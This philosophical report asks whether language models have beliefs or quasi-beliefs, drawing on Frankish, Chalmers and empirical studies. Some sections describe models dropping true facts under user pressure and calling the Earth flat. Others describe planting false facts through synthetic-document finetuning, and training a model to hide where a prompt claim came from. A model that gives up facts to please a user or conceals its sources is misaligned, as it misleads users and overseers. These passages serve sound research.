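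Frankish accepts that language models have a great many beliefs. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Honoré de Balzac married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. When he asked about the same fact in other ways, it replied that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that a fan who wanted to visit the town where he married should go there. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted these replies without ascribing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. But he also reports that it answered Paris in another trial, so its state may have been closer to Ellen's than this conversation suggests.

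Beliefs alone don't explain why anyone says anything. People speak because they want to inform, warn or persuade, and Frankish traces these wants to their needs as living, social creatures. A language model has no needs, so he sees no grounds for thinking that it wants to tell anyone about Balzac, for example. He proposes that an interpreter can predict its replies by ascribing only a desire to play the "chat game", just as the only desire needed to predict a chess computer's moves is a desire to play chess. In the chat game, a player receives text and must produce a response that is informative, truthful, relevant and clear by the standards of human conversation.

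On Frankish's view, every reply is a move in this game. A chatbot doesn't assert, advise, warn or apologise, although its users may feel informed or comforted. He calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they have plenty of beliefs and almost no desires.

Frankish compared language models' beliefs to what Dennett called opinions. An opinion is an attitude to a sentence, expressed mainly in talk, and it requires little understanding of what the sentence means. In Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, for example, a character reads in a newspaper that Balzac married in Berdychiv. Dennett never forgot the sentence and would have bet on it in a quiz, though without much conviction. People also use such sentences to decide what to do. Someone who accepts that she should avoid monosodium glutamate, and that a brand of crackers contains it, won't buy the crackers. Frankish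 thought that language models only manipulated the sentences and did not act on them.

The chat game was a better description of ChatGPT 3.5 than it is of current coding agents. Frankish says that if we considered only what people say, we might interpret them as playing the chat game too. We credit them with more desires because their talk is connected to everything else they do. By that reasoning, we may have to credit a model that edits files and runs tests with more desires as well. If it only wanted to make a good move in a conversation, a script that looked right would be enough. If it runs the script before replying, finds an error and fixes it, a desire for working code predicts its behaviour better.

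If Frankish counted running the script as another move in the game, the game would consist of doing whatever a helpful assistant does, and wanting to play it would be hard to distinguish from wanting to help. He ascribes a desire to a chess computer because doing so is useful, even though it has no needs, so a model's lack of needs wouldn't be a good reason for him to deny that it wants to help.

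### Proto-belief

Nobody seems to have worked out a definition of "proto-belief" for language models. The nearest thing is in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023), which argues that AI systems can have beliefs. It also suggests that little would probably be lost by calling these "belief-like states", meaning states similar but not identical to genuine beliefs. The category is wide enough to include a self-driving car's information about obstacles and a stored figure for the average house price in San Francisco.

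The prefix "proto-" suggests a state that will grow into belief, as a small child's grasp of "Daddy is a doctor" does once she learns what doctors are. A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed during use, so its states don't mature this way, although a later model's may come closer to belief. Anyone who calls a model's states proto-beliefs is therefore either predicting that later models will have beliefs or just using another word for "belief-like".

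### Alief and subdoxastic states

The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler coined "alief" for a person's automatic, habitual response to how things seem, which can conflict with what the person believes. Visitors to the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believe it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, but many tremble. Gendler would say they alieve that they are in danger.

Schwitzgebel describes similar conflicts without adding a second state. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he discusses people who sincerely judge that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as though they weren't. An earlier draft (Schwitzgebel 2008) describes Kaipeng, a character who is convinced by Stoic arguments that death is not bad but still trembles. On his view, such people are in between believing and not believing what they profess.

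Alief fits one kind of mistake that a chatbot might make. Suppose a user has said that their machine runs Windows. The chatbot confirms this when asked, but halfway through a long script it writes a Linux command, because Linux commands usually follow the sort of line it has just written. This looks like a habit overriding information the chatbot has, and "alief" would be a reasonable name for it, except that Gendler's aliefs normally also involve feeling. But the term doesn't cover the chatbot's successes. If it writes Windows commands for one machine and Linux commands for another, according to what the user has said about each, it is doing something more flexible than following a habit.

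Stephen Stich calls states "subdoxastic" if they help to produce beliefs without being beliefs. For example, English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical because their brains apply rules that most of them can't state. According to Stich, people have no conscious access to such states, and the states are largely cut off from inference. Suppose a linguist believes that if English has a certain rule, a rival's theory is false. Her brain may apply that rule whenever she speaks, but she won't conclude from this that her rival is wrong, as she would if she believed that English had the rule.

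It is unclear how to apply the test of conscious access to a language model, but we can apply the test of inference. Many of a network's internal states probably fail it and are plausibly subdoxastic, such as those that register early in processing whether a sentence contains "not". The state behind the answers about Balzac fits that category poorly, because ChatGPT used the same fact to answer questions about his bride and about a stranger's travel plans.

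A sceptic could still try to explain everything models do by appealing to states that fall short of belief. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* considers this view when discussing models' ability to use new names for new things, and agrees that the ability is stronger evidence for generic "representational states" than for beliefs. We should expect this, since the generic claim is weaker. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) adds that it is a stretch to call degrees of confidence the best explanation of abilities such as spatial reasoning, since the model might only be registering patterns in language. This is a good reason to demand more evidence. But "representational state" covers everything from the detection of "not" to the fact about Balzac, so the sceptic would still need another term to distinguish them.

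### Alien content

The terms so far come from the study of people or animals. Although Cappelen and Dever defend the view that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires in the full sense, they suggest that AI systems might also have states with content that people couldn't express. They are speculating about AI systems in general, and argue only that such content is possible.

In one of their examples, members of a community have begun to die younger. Researchers feed medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else into an AI system, which identifies a crucial factor and points to instances of it: some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an unknown disease, or it might cut across every category people have, so that they couldn't even work out what sort of thing to look for. In a stranger example, a system that draws maps keeps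 improving its own methods until its maps mix space, time and politics in ways nobody can read.

Cappelen and Dever also discuss an experiment in which Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe what activates individual neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 linked one neuron to certainty and confidence, although the word "police" activated it too. Its best description of another was "truth, skin, or sun", and it described only a small fraction of the neurons well. They say that these odd mixtures might be a sign of content that no human has, but that such results don't straightforwardly show this. A more ordinary explanation is that one neuron may help represent several familiar things.

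If an AI system did have alien content, they think people could still communicate with it to some extent. One method, which they call bridging, is to find the closest human content. "Ouch" doesn't mean the same as "I am in pain", since it expresses pain without reporting it, but someone who treats it as if it did will usually respond sensibly. The other method, integration, is to adopt the system's concept by using a new word for whatever the system is picking out.

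Alien content would not by itself show that a model has a new kind of attitude. If a system took the mysterious factor to be present, looked for it in new places and gave up the idea when the evidence went against it, it would be treating the factor much as people treat what they believe, and its attitude would be an ordinary one. At one point, though, Cappelen and Dever go further and say that familiar AI systems perhaps have "nothing like desires, and states only analogically like beliefs". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. They adapted the chapter from an earlier paper, which may explain the difference.

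### A label for every context

A more radical suggestion is to give up general terms such as "quasi-belief" and name a separate state for each context. The coding assistant would have one state about Linux when it writes scripts and another when it answers direct questions, each with its own list of which normal consequences of belief hold and which don't. The worry is that a general term leads people to assume that a model that resembles a believer in familiar cases will also resemble one in unfamiliar cases. Similarly, justifications that people make up after the fact look like reasoning, but it would be a mistake to rely on them as a slightly weaker version of it.

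The warning is fair, but we would lose most of what makes talk of belief useful if we used the labels. Saying that Geraldine has a lunchtime belief and a late-night belief is accurate, but it doesn't help us predict what she will say when a teacher rings to discuss her son. Ascribing a belief tells us something about situations we haven't yet seen, which a list of context-specific states can't do because it only records what we have already observed.

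Some evidence also suggests that we don't need so many labels. Replacing the single degree of belief in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* with two hidden numbers made no detectable difference to the predictions, though it should have improved them if a model had one state for stating probabilities and another for making decisions. Long conversations, in which a model's representations can shift, may be a harder case. It seems best to keep the general term and note where it fails, as Schwitzgebel does when he describes Ellen.

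### What would show that a state is new?

*Belief and representation in nonhuman animals* asks whether observable similarities between human and animal behaviour justify concluding that both involve the same psychological kind. For language models, we also have to ask when differences justify concluding that the kinds are distinct. Different machinery isn't enough, because insects see without eyes like ours. Gaps in a model's performance aren't enough either, because Ellen's grasp of Spanish has gaps and she hasn't acquired a new kind of attitude.

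*Are language models rational?* (2024) offers a more promising test. It argues that beliefs differ from other representational states in the standards of correctness that govern them. A belief is correct only if it is true, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. So a state would be a new kind if its standard of correctness applied to no human attitude.

Pretraining suggests a candidate for a separate kind of state, since it rewards a model for continuing a text as its author did, whether or not the author was right. Such a state would be correct when a claim fits the surrounding text. In a health leaflet, a model in this state would write that swallowed chewing gum passes through the body normally. In a memoir about a superstitious grandmother, it would write that the gum stays in the stomach for seven years, as would a writer who knew better. The two might differ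 if a user broke off from the memoir to say that her son had just swallowed some gum and to ask whether he needed a doctor. The writer would drop the grandmother's opinions at once, but a model guided only by fit might not.

If a model kept repeating the myth in cases like this, and researchers could predict from the surrounding text when it would do so, they would have good evidence for a state other than belief. The new category would be more useful than "belief, with lapses" because it would let them predict the lapses. Frankish similarly considers whether an interpretation helps with prediction when he discusses treating chatbots as trying only to predict the next word. He thinks this interpretation might be possible, but that it would require ascribing such detailed beliefs about sequences of words that it would be little help in predicting the replies.

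In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, degrees of belief predicted weaker models' answers less well than capable models' answers, as we would expect if the weaker models were poor examples of believers. A new category would have to explain this result better. If models' states were of a different kind, there would be no obvious reason for the mismatch with belief to shrink as models improved. Training might only teach models to behave more like believers while their inner states remain unlike beliefs, but Friedman and Duede would doubt that internal evidence alone could establish this. And if this difference never affected what models did, few people would need a word for it.

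A model can treat the same machine as running Windows in one conversation and Linux in another, at the same time and without any sign of conflict. No person's beliefs work like that, so the model's states may seem to be something new. This is puzzling only if both states belong to the model. If each conversation has its own beliefs or quasi-beliefs, as Chalmers proposes, the case is no stranger than two programmers having been told different things about the same machine.

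## Do models behave consistently enough to have quasi-beliefs?

Ascribing quasi-beliefs to each conversation separately explains how a model can treat one programmer's machine as running Windows and another's as running Linux. It doesn't explain a chatbot that contradicts itself within one conversation, or that changes its answer when a user rewords the question. Anyone who ascribes a quasi-belief is predicting how the system will answer other questions, which isn't possible if its answers are inconsistent.

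### The instability objection

Congdon bases his version of this objection on role-play. He accepts that a few preferences persist across a model's conversations, such as the Claude models' support for animal welfare, but he thinks they are sparse. Mostly, he says, a model predicts what a helpful assistant would say, because its training has made that its default scenario. If a user steers it into playing a villain, the scenario changes and its apparent beliefs reverse at once. Congdon argues that if one prompt can reverse them, "quasi-belief" describes a highly context-dependent prediction rather than a psychological state. He suggests it may be more useful to say that AI systems "predict" and "steer" than that they believe and desire.

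Chalmers considers the objection that models are too unstable to be usefully interpreted, and replies that a core of consistency is enough. An interpreter can ascribe quasi-beliefs to a model on subjects where its answers fit together, and should say the model has none on subjects where they don't. He thinks experience with current models suggests that the core is reasonably extensive.

On this reply, models lack many of the quasi-beliefs they seem to have, and the dispute is about how large the core is. General experience with chatbots can't settle that, since people notice different things, but it does suggest looking more closely at what the villain prompt changes. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a jewel thief planning to rob the Louvre. The thief will express contempt for the law, but he will still go to Paris, since the story wouldn't work otherwise, and if he knows the museum's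 opening hours he will avoid the crowds. So the prompt reverses what the character professes to value but changes little of what he takes to be true about the world. Congdon is right that the reversal happens without any evidence, unlike the assistant's switch to Windows commands when the programmer mentions Windows.

In a blog post, Wilder, a computer scientist who studies how language models make decisions, describes two extremes. One is an agent whose response to one situation can't be used to infer anything about its response to another, so it can't be said to hold beliefs. The other is an agent that always acts exactly as probability theory and its own goals require. People fall somewhere in between. Like Dennett, Wilder thinks anyone interpreting an agent has to assume it is at least roughly rational.

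### Sixteen questions about one patient

Wilder and the economist Alex Smolin measured where models fall between these extremes in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the September 2026 paper with the formula for kidney tests. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three subjects. The models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

The medical cases were profiles of real people from an American health survey. One described a 70-year-old man of normal weight with no diabetes or high blood pressure. For the second subject, the model read the record of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to identify the werewolves among them, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. For the third, it read a description of a survey experiment and judged which of two groups would give the higher average response.

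For every case, Smolin and Wilder made 16 separate requests. Three asked how likely the claim was, as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for a decision on stated terms, in three kinds of wording with four versions of each:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least some threshold.
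- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs r times as much as a needless screening.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.

A model that has a settled degree of belief and maximises the expected result should give the same answer to all three wordings. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth p × r − (1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). Comparing the harm of a missed case with the harm of a needless screening gives the same threshold. The values of r were 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of one third, 20%, 10% and 5%.

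Smolin and Wilder fitted their formula on four fifths of the cases and tested it on the remaining fifth. They inferred z, the degree of belief, from a model's three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. For the most capable models, whose predictions ranked cases well, z also accounted for between 60% and 90% of the variation in the answers. These models almost always acted when z was above some value and almost never acted when it was below. The weaker models were also more likely to act when z was higher, but the relationship was weak and noisy.

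In that test, each kind of request had its own fitted α and β. This gives the formula some help, because an interpreter who meets a new kind of request has no earlier answers to fit. So Smolin and Wilder also tried a single rule for all the decisions that came with stated terms:

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit z − logit τ].

Here τ is the threshold implied by the instructions, α is the model's general readiness to act, and β measures how sharply its choice depends on the gap between z and τ. Suppose α = 0, β = 2, and the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease is z = 0.6, which gives odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the threshold is one third, its odds are 0.5, so the model's odds are three times as high. Because β multiplies the logarithm of this ratio, setting β = 2 squares the ratio, giving odds of 9 to 1 in favour of acting, or a probability of 0.9. If the threshold is 0.75,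 its odds are 3, so the ratio is 0.5, and squaring it gives odds of 0.25, or a probability of 0.2. (Smolin and Wilder used no threshold above one third, so the second case is only an illustration.) The same quasi-belief usually leads to screening under the first instruction but not under the second, as we would expect of a belief.

They fitted α and β on two of the wordings and predicted answers to the third. They then did the same with the subjects, and finally changed the wording and the subject together. For the most capable models, the predictions remained highly accurate, accounting for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For the weaker models, the predictions were much worse than when the formula was fitted on the same kind of request. This is good evidence that the strong models' answers depend on something general, and that the formula wasn't just fitted to how a model responds to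 one prompt.

Rewording the request affected weaker models far more. They often needed a higher z to act when the request was a bet, and a weak model might put an event at 60% and then turn down a bet on it at two to one. Smolin and Wilder point out that a dislike of risk could explain some of this and that people are inconsistent in similar ways. They think weaker models can still be described as having degrees of belief, but not ones that work like probabilities. These effects had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

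For those models, the objection that rewording a question changes the answer is no longer a good reason to deny that they have quasi-beliefs, at least about questions like these. Asking one of the best models for a probability gives over 90% of the above-chance predictive success that comes from using all its other answers.

But nobody in this experiment tried to persuade the model to change its answer. Each request gave the full facts of the case and asked for one decision, and the user had no reason to prefer one answer over another. A model could also be coherent but consistently wrong about a patient.

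### Five truths under pressure

Sokol and colleagues used a much less friendly situation to study whether models have core beliefs, meaning beliefs on which a great many others depend. You can be sure of something without it being a core belief. You may be sure that a friend lives in Germany, but if someone tells you the friend has moved away, you will probably just update your view. Accepting that 2 + 2 = 5, however, would mean giving up counting, measurement and everything that relies on them. Sokol and colleagues argue that people protect core beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them.

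The user insisted that Barcelona was the capital of Spain, that the Earth was flat, that 2 + 2 = 5, that evolution was false and that the Apollo Moon landing was fake. Sokol and colleagues regard the fact that Madrid is the capital as the least central of the five the user denied, and included it because it is well known and connected to many other facts.

For evolution, the user first got each model to agree that it and the user were partners who needed shared beliefs, then made denying evolution a condition of the partnership. DeepSeek Reasoner said the Earth was flat after the user asked it to take a risk and stop hiding behind its training data. GPT-4o went further and described a world where ships recede without dipping below the horizon and the sun circles overhead like a lamp.

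The models tested in February 2026 held out better than the earlier ones. They often spotted the contradiction the user was setting up and rejected the premise that caused it, and some let the conversation stall rather than give up the fact. The most resistant models gave way only when the user stopped discussing the claim and described the models' own habits of argument, such as conceding a point and then finding a graceful way to stop talking.

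Many people who couldn't answer an argument against a fact would admit that and keep believing the fact. Someone who can't find the flaw in Zeno's argument that motion is impossible, for example, still expects to be able to walk to the shops. None of the models that gave up a fact responded this way. Sokol and colleagues conclude that models treat these truths as claims to be defended with reasons, and drop them when they have no more reasons to offer.

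They don't claim that models lack all core beliefs or have no internal representation of these facts. They didn't compare the five truths with trivial ones, so their method doesn't show that the five are as easy to dislodge. A model that gave way without changing its view was not necessarily humouring the user. It might have been following what it took to be an instruction, or it might have lost track of what it had said earlier.

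These results count against the stability that Schwitzgebel requires for belief*, but a quasi-belief need not be a core belief, and most of people's beliefs aren't core either. Quasi-belief depends on how best to interpret the model after it gives way. Suppose the user who had persuaded GPT-4o that the Earth is flat then asked how long a direct flight from Sydney to Santiago takes. The usual flat-Earth map has the North Pole at the centre and the two cities near opposite edges, which would make the flight impossibly long. If GPT-4o gave the ordinary answer of about twelve hours, the best interpretation would be that it had been telling the user what he wanted to hear. If it said that no plane could fly that far, we would have some reason to think that its quasi-belief had changed for that conversation.

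### Facts that training implants

Researchers can also study how firmly a model holds a fact by planting a false one and seeing how far its effects reach. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of planting 24 false claims. The first was to argue persuasively for the claim in the system prompt, the text a model reads before the conversation starts. The second was to edit the parts of the network associated with the fact. The third, synthetic document finetuning, was to have a language model write 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and then train the model being tested on those documents mixed with ordinary web text.

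One study measured "belief depth", which has three parts: whether the model applies a claim to related matters, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether it represents the claim internally as it represents real knowledge. One of the false claims was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that had absorbed this should write the higher temperature into code for a smart oven, and should allow for extra wear when estimating a bakery's oven maintenance costs.

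Both the prompt and the documents made Llama 3.3 70B apply most of the claims in this way, while direct editing mostly failed. The effects of the prompt and the documents differed when Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe". Models that had only read a prompt went back to the truth much more often, while those trained on documents mostly kept the false claim. The document-trained models also kept defending the claim in four-turn debates with another AI model, and often tried to persuade it. Letting them reason for longer made almost no difference. One noted in its reasoning that 350°F was the common advice and still chose 450°F.

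Training was less successful with claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but marked it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. The model is much like Geraldine, whose view of her son depends on her situation, and there may be no good single answer about what it quasi-believes about gravity.

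Slocum and colleagues' results suggest a reply to Congdon. A prompt alone can make a model act on a false claim across many tasks, but a direct challenge often undoes this. A change made by training usually survives the same challenge. We can therefore tell from behaviour whether a model has adopted a claim temporarily or quasi-believes it more lastingly. This distinction is useful, and the words "predict" and "steer" don't capture it.

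A recent experiment complicates this contrast between prompting and training. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. The training used documents about thousands of false claims, with each document's claim in the marked part. They then tested the model on claims it had never seen, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A user might then ask how high Canada's capital is above sea level.

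The original model, Qwen3-8B, often went along with such claims but attributed them to the prompt, as a person does when working from an assumption. Sutradhar and Roger counted a reply only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt, even in its private reasoning. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's replies met this criterion. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after training on 10,000.

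When the user said twice that reliable sources contradicted the claim, though, the model held on to it less often than a model trained on documents about that one claim. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt improved this, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that the reward may only have taught the model to avoid mentioning its source. They also looked inside the network and found little sign that it represented the claims as false, whereas the original model clearly did. By "believes" they mean only that the model behaves as if the claim were true, so their measure is effectively one of quasi-belief.

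So whether a prompt produces a firm quasi-belief depends partly on how developers have trained the model to treat that part of the prompt. These models were fairly small, and a more capable one might be better at noticing false claims, such as that Canada's capital is in the Himalayas.

### Why the findings fit together

Smolin and Wilder found that strong models are coherent, while Sokol and colleagues found that a determined user can talk strong models out of almost anything. These findings can both be right because the studies disturbed the models differently. Smolin and Wilder reworded requests without giving the model a reason to favour one answer. Sokol and colleagues designed conversations in which the user repeatedly pushed for a particular answer.

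A model's replies depend on its quasi-desires as well as its quasi-beliefs. An interpreter who ascribes to a chatbot the quasi-belief that the Earth is round and a quasi-desire to satisfy the user can explain why it first refuses to say otherwise and why it eventually gives in. But this kind of explanation could be used to excuse any inconsistency if nobody tested it. The flight from Sydney to Santiago would be one test. Another would be to tell the model, after it had given in, to answer according to what it actually believes, as Slocum and colleagues did. Sokol and colleagues suggest checking whether the model's internal representation of the fact changes when it gives in.

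Differences between models matter as much as differences between disturbances. GPT-5.6 Terra seems consistent enough to have a precise degree of quasi-belief about a patient's kidneys, but Gemma 3 4B does not. Chalmers's core of consistency seems large in the best current models and includes matters they have to work out as well as famous facts. Congdon's point still applies to a model's stated values and to any claim that matters a great deal to the user.

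### Who or what has the quasi-belief?

So far this report has used "the model" to mean several different things. Contradictory answers show inconsistency only if the same thing gave them, and that thing could be, for example, the trained model, the hardware it runs on, a running instance, a conversation or a character.

Chalmers argues that we talk to a thread, a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. Congdon sets out Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the alternatives. The trained model is only a set of numbers, which do nothing until a computer runs them. Chalmers rejects a particular piece of hardware because it serves many users at once and a conversation can move from one machine to another between messages. He also rejects a virtual instance, meaning a running copy of the model that several machines may carry in turn, because a company can switch a conversation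 to a different model without seeming to replace whoever the user is talking to. He concludes that the thread is a series of instances, each taking over the conversation's history from the one before.

The quasi-belief that the programmer's machine runs Linux clearly belongs to the conversation thread. The weights contain nothing about that machine, and neither do other users' conversations. If a new instance takes over the conversation tomorrow, it will receive the text that mentions Linux and keep writing Linux commands.

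Congdon mostly accepts this but thinks threads may be less solid than they seem. A provider could in principle alternate between two companies' models from one token to the next, and he expects that the text would still make sense. He suggests that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of the single token. But the point of ascribing a quasi-belief is to predict further answers, and something that lasts for only one token gives none. If the alternating models kept treating the machine as a Linux machine, it would be natural to ascribe the quasi-belief to the conversation.

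Beckmann and Butlin ask which of these entities would be a mind if any of them were, and they think the virtual instance has a better case than Chalmers allows. As a network writes, it uses internal results it computed for earlier tokens, as well as the text itself. They argue that these links between earlier and later processing resemble psychological connections over time. Their two other leading candidates are, roughly, a persona, or character, as one instance plays it and a persona that belongs to the model across all its conversations.

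One appealing option is to attribute the views of Congdon's villain to a character. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend characters against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who calls them an illusion. Birch points out that one reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with only a written record to connect them. Keeling and Street answer that a character emerges from the conversation, as the user and the model each try to work out what the other thinks. On their view, a character can survive a change of machine because it was never inside any of the machines.

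They hold that a character really has mental states if we need to ascribe them to predict the conversation efficiently and accurately. This excludes some characters. When two friends play Dungeons & Dragons as a ruthless queen and a talkative bard, we can predict the game more simply and reliably by ascribing beliefs to the players, who know the rules and want to have fun, than by ascribing them to the characters. So on this view the queen and the bard have no mental states of their own.

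Keeling and Street don't think the same goes for chatbots, but it does seem to when a user has just asked a chatbot to play a villain. If the chatbot drops the part when asked and otherwise stays in it, we can predict everything the villain does by saying that the chatbot quasi-desires to play a villain well. In that case the villain, like the queen, has no quasi-beliefs, and the chatbot's own quasi-beliefs haven't been inverted. The case for attributing quasi-beliefs to the character is stronger when training has instilled that character in the model. After Open Character Training, the model that played figures such as Darwin usually defended their claims when challenged, so an interpreter who attributed to it only a desire to play the role would keep wrongly expecting it to step out of character.

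Smolin and Wilder devised a way to measure how much of a quasi-belief belongs to the model and how much to a particular instance. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 30 cases from each subject and had each model write five separate passages of reasoning about each case without settling on a number. They then returned to the end of each passage and asked for a probability five times, so each model gave 750 answers per subject.

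One passage of reasoning about the 70-year-old patient might dwell on his age, and another on his lack of diabetes. Among answers about the same case, the passage an answer followed accounted for about half of the variation, which shouldn't happen if the model alone had the degree of belief. The other half appeared among answers that followed the same passage, so an instance's degree of belief isn't perfectly settled either.

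Smolin and Wilder then ran a version with 20 passages per case and all 16 requests after each one. Answers usually predicted each other better, and sometimes much better, when they followed the same passage, but they still had some predictive value across passages. So instances of the same model tend to share quasi-beliefs about a case, and each also forms its own as it reasons. Neither model was among the strongest in the study, and a better reasoner might reach the same conclusion more often however it started.

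Whether a quasi-belief is best ascribed to the model or to the conversation therefore depends on the claim. "Paris is in France" belongs to the model, because every conversation starts with it. So does "cakes bake at 450°F" when researchers have trained it in. "This machine runs Linux" belongs to the conversation, as does a claim that Sutradhar and Roger put in the prompt. A judgement about the patient's kidneys belongs partly to both. We don't usually think that a person's beliefs are spread over several owners, but the idea is less odd for quasi-beliefs, which we ascribe to predict behaviour.

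If we can always introduce another bearer of quasi-beliefs, we can explain away any inconsistency. A chatbot that says iron and then cobalt would just be two believers who disagree. Wilder asks whether a model that plays several very different characters is a platform that runs many agents, or one agent with beliefs of its own that the characters conceal. If it is one agent, some of the inconsistencies between the characters may show that its beliefs are incoherent. To keep inconsistencies as evidence, we have to identify the bearer by something other than the answers we are trying to explain, such as where a conversation begins or what a user has asked the chatbot to play, and then check that this way of identifying it predicts answers we haven't yet seen. The thread passes this test for the Linux machine. Only the contradiction separates the believer in iron from the believer in cobalt,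 so that chatbot has one inconsistent view of the periodic table.

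## What does each label commit its user to, and can it stay neutral?

Some labels bring standards of correctness with them, and others don't. A student who says that iron is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, and then says that cobalt is, has made a mistake and ought to correct it. It is less obvious that a chatbot that gives the same two answers ought to do anything, and that depends partly on which label we apply to it. The labels also differ in whether they commit their user to claims about what is inside the system, to its being conscious, or to denying that it really believes anything.

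| Label | An internal state of a certain kind? | Consciousness? | Rational norms? | The absence of real belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Yes for representationalists, otherwise no | Only on some views | Yes, on some common views | No |
| Quasi-belief | No | No | No, though the interpreter must assume rough consistency | No |
| Belief* | No | No | No, though a very inconsistent system doesn't qualify | No |
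| G-belief | Yes, on the main version of the definition | No | Only a standard that comes from the state's function | No |
| Belief-like representation | Yes | No | No, though accuracy and coherence help a state to qualify | No |
| Borderline belief | Depends on the theory of belief | No, but the lack of it may be what makes the case borderline | Unclear | Partly: the speaker denies that the system clearly believes |
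| State of a new kind | Usually | No | Perhaps norms of its own | Yes |

According to Friedman and Duede, representationalism requires the internal state to have content that can be true or false and to be able to cause things to happen.

The labels quasi-belief, belief*, g-belief and belief-like representation can all be neutral about whether a system really believes, because real believers can meet their definitions too. Anyone who uses "borderline belief" has already taken a position on that question.

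### Is a false quasi-belief a fault?

*Are language models rational?*, by the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists, holds that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. If that is right, a false belief is defective simply because it is false. A man who wrongly believes he is the head chef at a French restaurant has a defective belief, even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen.

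Hofweber and colleagues doubt that pretraining alone can give a model any states with this standard, because it rewards the model only for matching its training text. A simple but false picture of the world might even help the model match that text more efficiently than a true one. A model that relied on the false picture would then be working properly, so its false states would not be defective and therefore would not be beliefs.

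Posttraining can change this. If people reward a model for being truthful, its internal states can acquire the function of being true, and Hofweber and colleagues think they can then become beliefs. The same might apply to a model connected to a camera, or to one whose developers chose its training text because it was true, but it isn't enough for most of the text to happen to be true.

This also affects whether inconsistency is a fault. Hofweber and colleagues call a toaster arational because standards of rationality don't apply to it, whereas a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational. Text from the internet is full of contradictions, so a model that only has to match it doesn't need to be consistent and is more like the toaster. A chatbot trained for truthfulness may be more like the person, because two contradictory beliefs can't both be true.

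Hofweber and colleagues admit that people who rate a model's replies can reward only what they think is true. A rater who thinks that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years will reward a model for agreeing. The researchers point out that a similar worry arises for people, whose senses may connect them only to how things appear. The comparison helps if raters' mistakes are occasional, as optical illusions are. But where most raters share a mistake, the training favours agreeing with them, and it is hard to see how the resulting states have truth as their standard.

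Hernandez Flowerman reaches a much less favourable conclusion for models, arguing that their structure prevents them from having beliefs if belief has any norm at all, even one that holds only trivially as part of the concept. Hofweber and colleagues accept that belief has a norm but still allow that some models have beliefs, so the disagreement seems to be over whether training can make a system subject to a norm. Training can clearly give a state a function, but that may not be enough. For example, a heart that pumps badly is defective because it fails at its function, but nobody blames it for breaking a norm.

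Quasi-belief avoids this dispute because its definition contains no norm. The assistant's false quasi-belief that the machine ran Linux was a problem only relative to what the assistant quasi-desired and what the programmer needed. If the programmer had only wanted some Linux commands to show a class, the false quasi-belief would have done no harm and had no other defect. A false g-belief is a little different. Its function is to guide behaviour that succeeds if the g-belief is true, so a false one may fail at that function even when nobody minds the result.

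Inconsistency has different consequences for belief and quasi-belief. If Ana says that the shop is open on Sundays and also that it never is, we can tell her that she ought to give up one of these beliefs. If a chatbot does the same, an interpreter may decide that it has no quasi-belief about the shop, as Chalmers recommends for subjects on which a model's answers don't fit together. The chatbot hasn't broken a rule, because rough consistency is a condition for having quasi-beliefs.

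Developers may still want their systems to be consistent, but they should be careful about how they achieve this. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, imagines an agent that inspects some software and correctly concludes, by sound reasoning, that attackers could exploit it. A reviewer with an excellent record then finds no particular error but warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion. It now believes something it judges itself unjustified in believing, a condition philosophers call epistemic akrasia.

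A norm against this combination doesn't determine which part the agent should give up. Some philosophers hold that it should give up its conclusion, others that it should give up the mistaken judgement about its reasoning, and others that it may keep both. The best case for always giving up the conclusion is that the agent's criticisms of its own reasoning are usually right and it can't tell when they're wrong. Agolli replies that this argument can fail for AI agents, because the process that decides whether to keep a conclusion may use information that isn't available to the agent's self-assessment. Giving up every criticised conclusion would then mean losing good ones.

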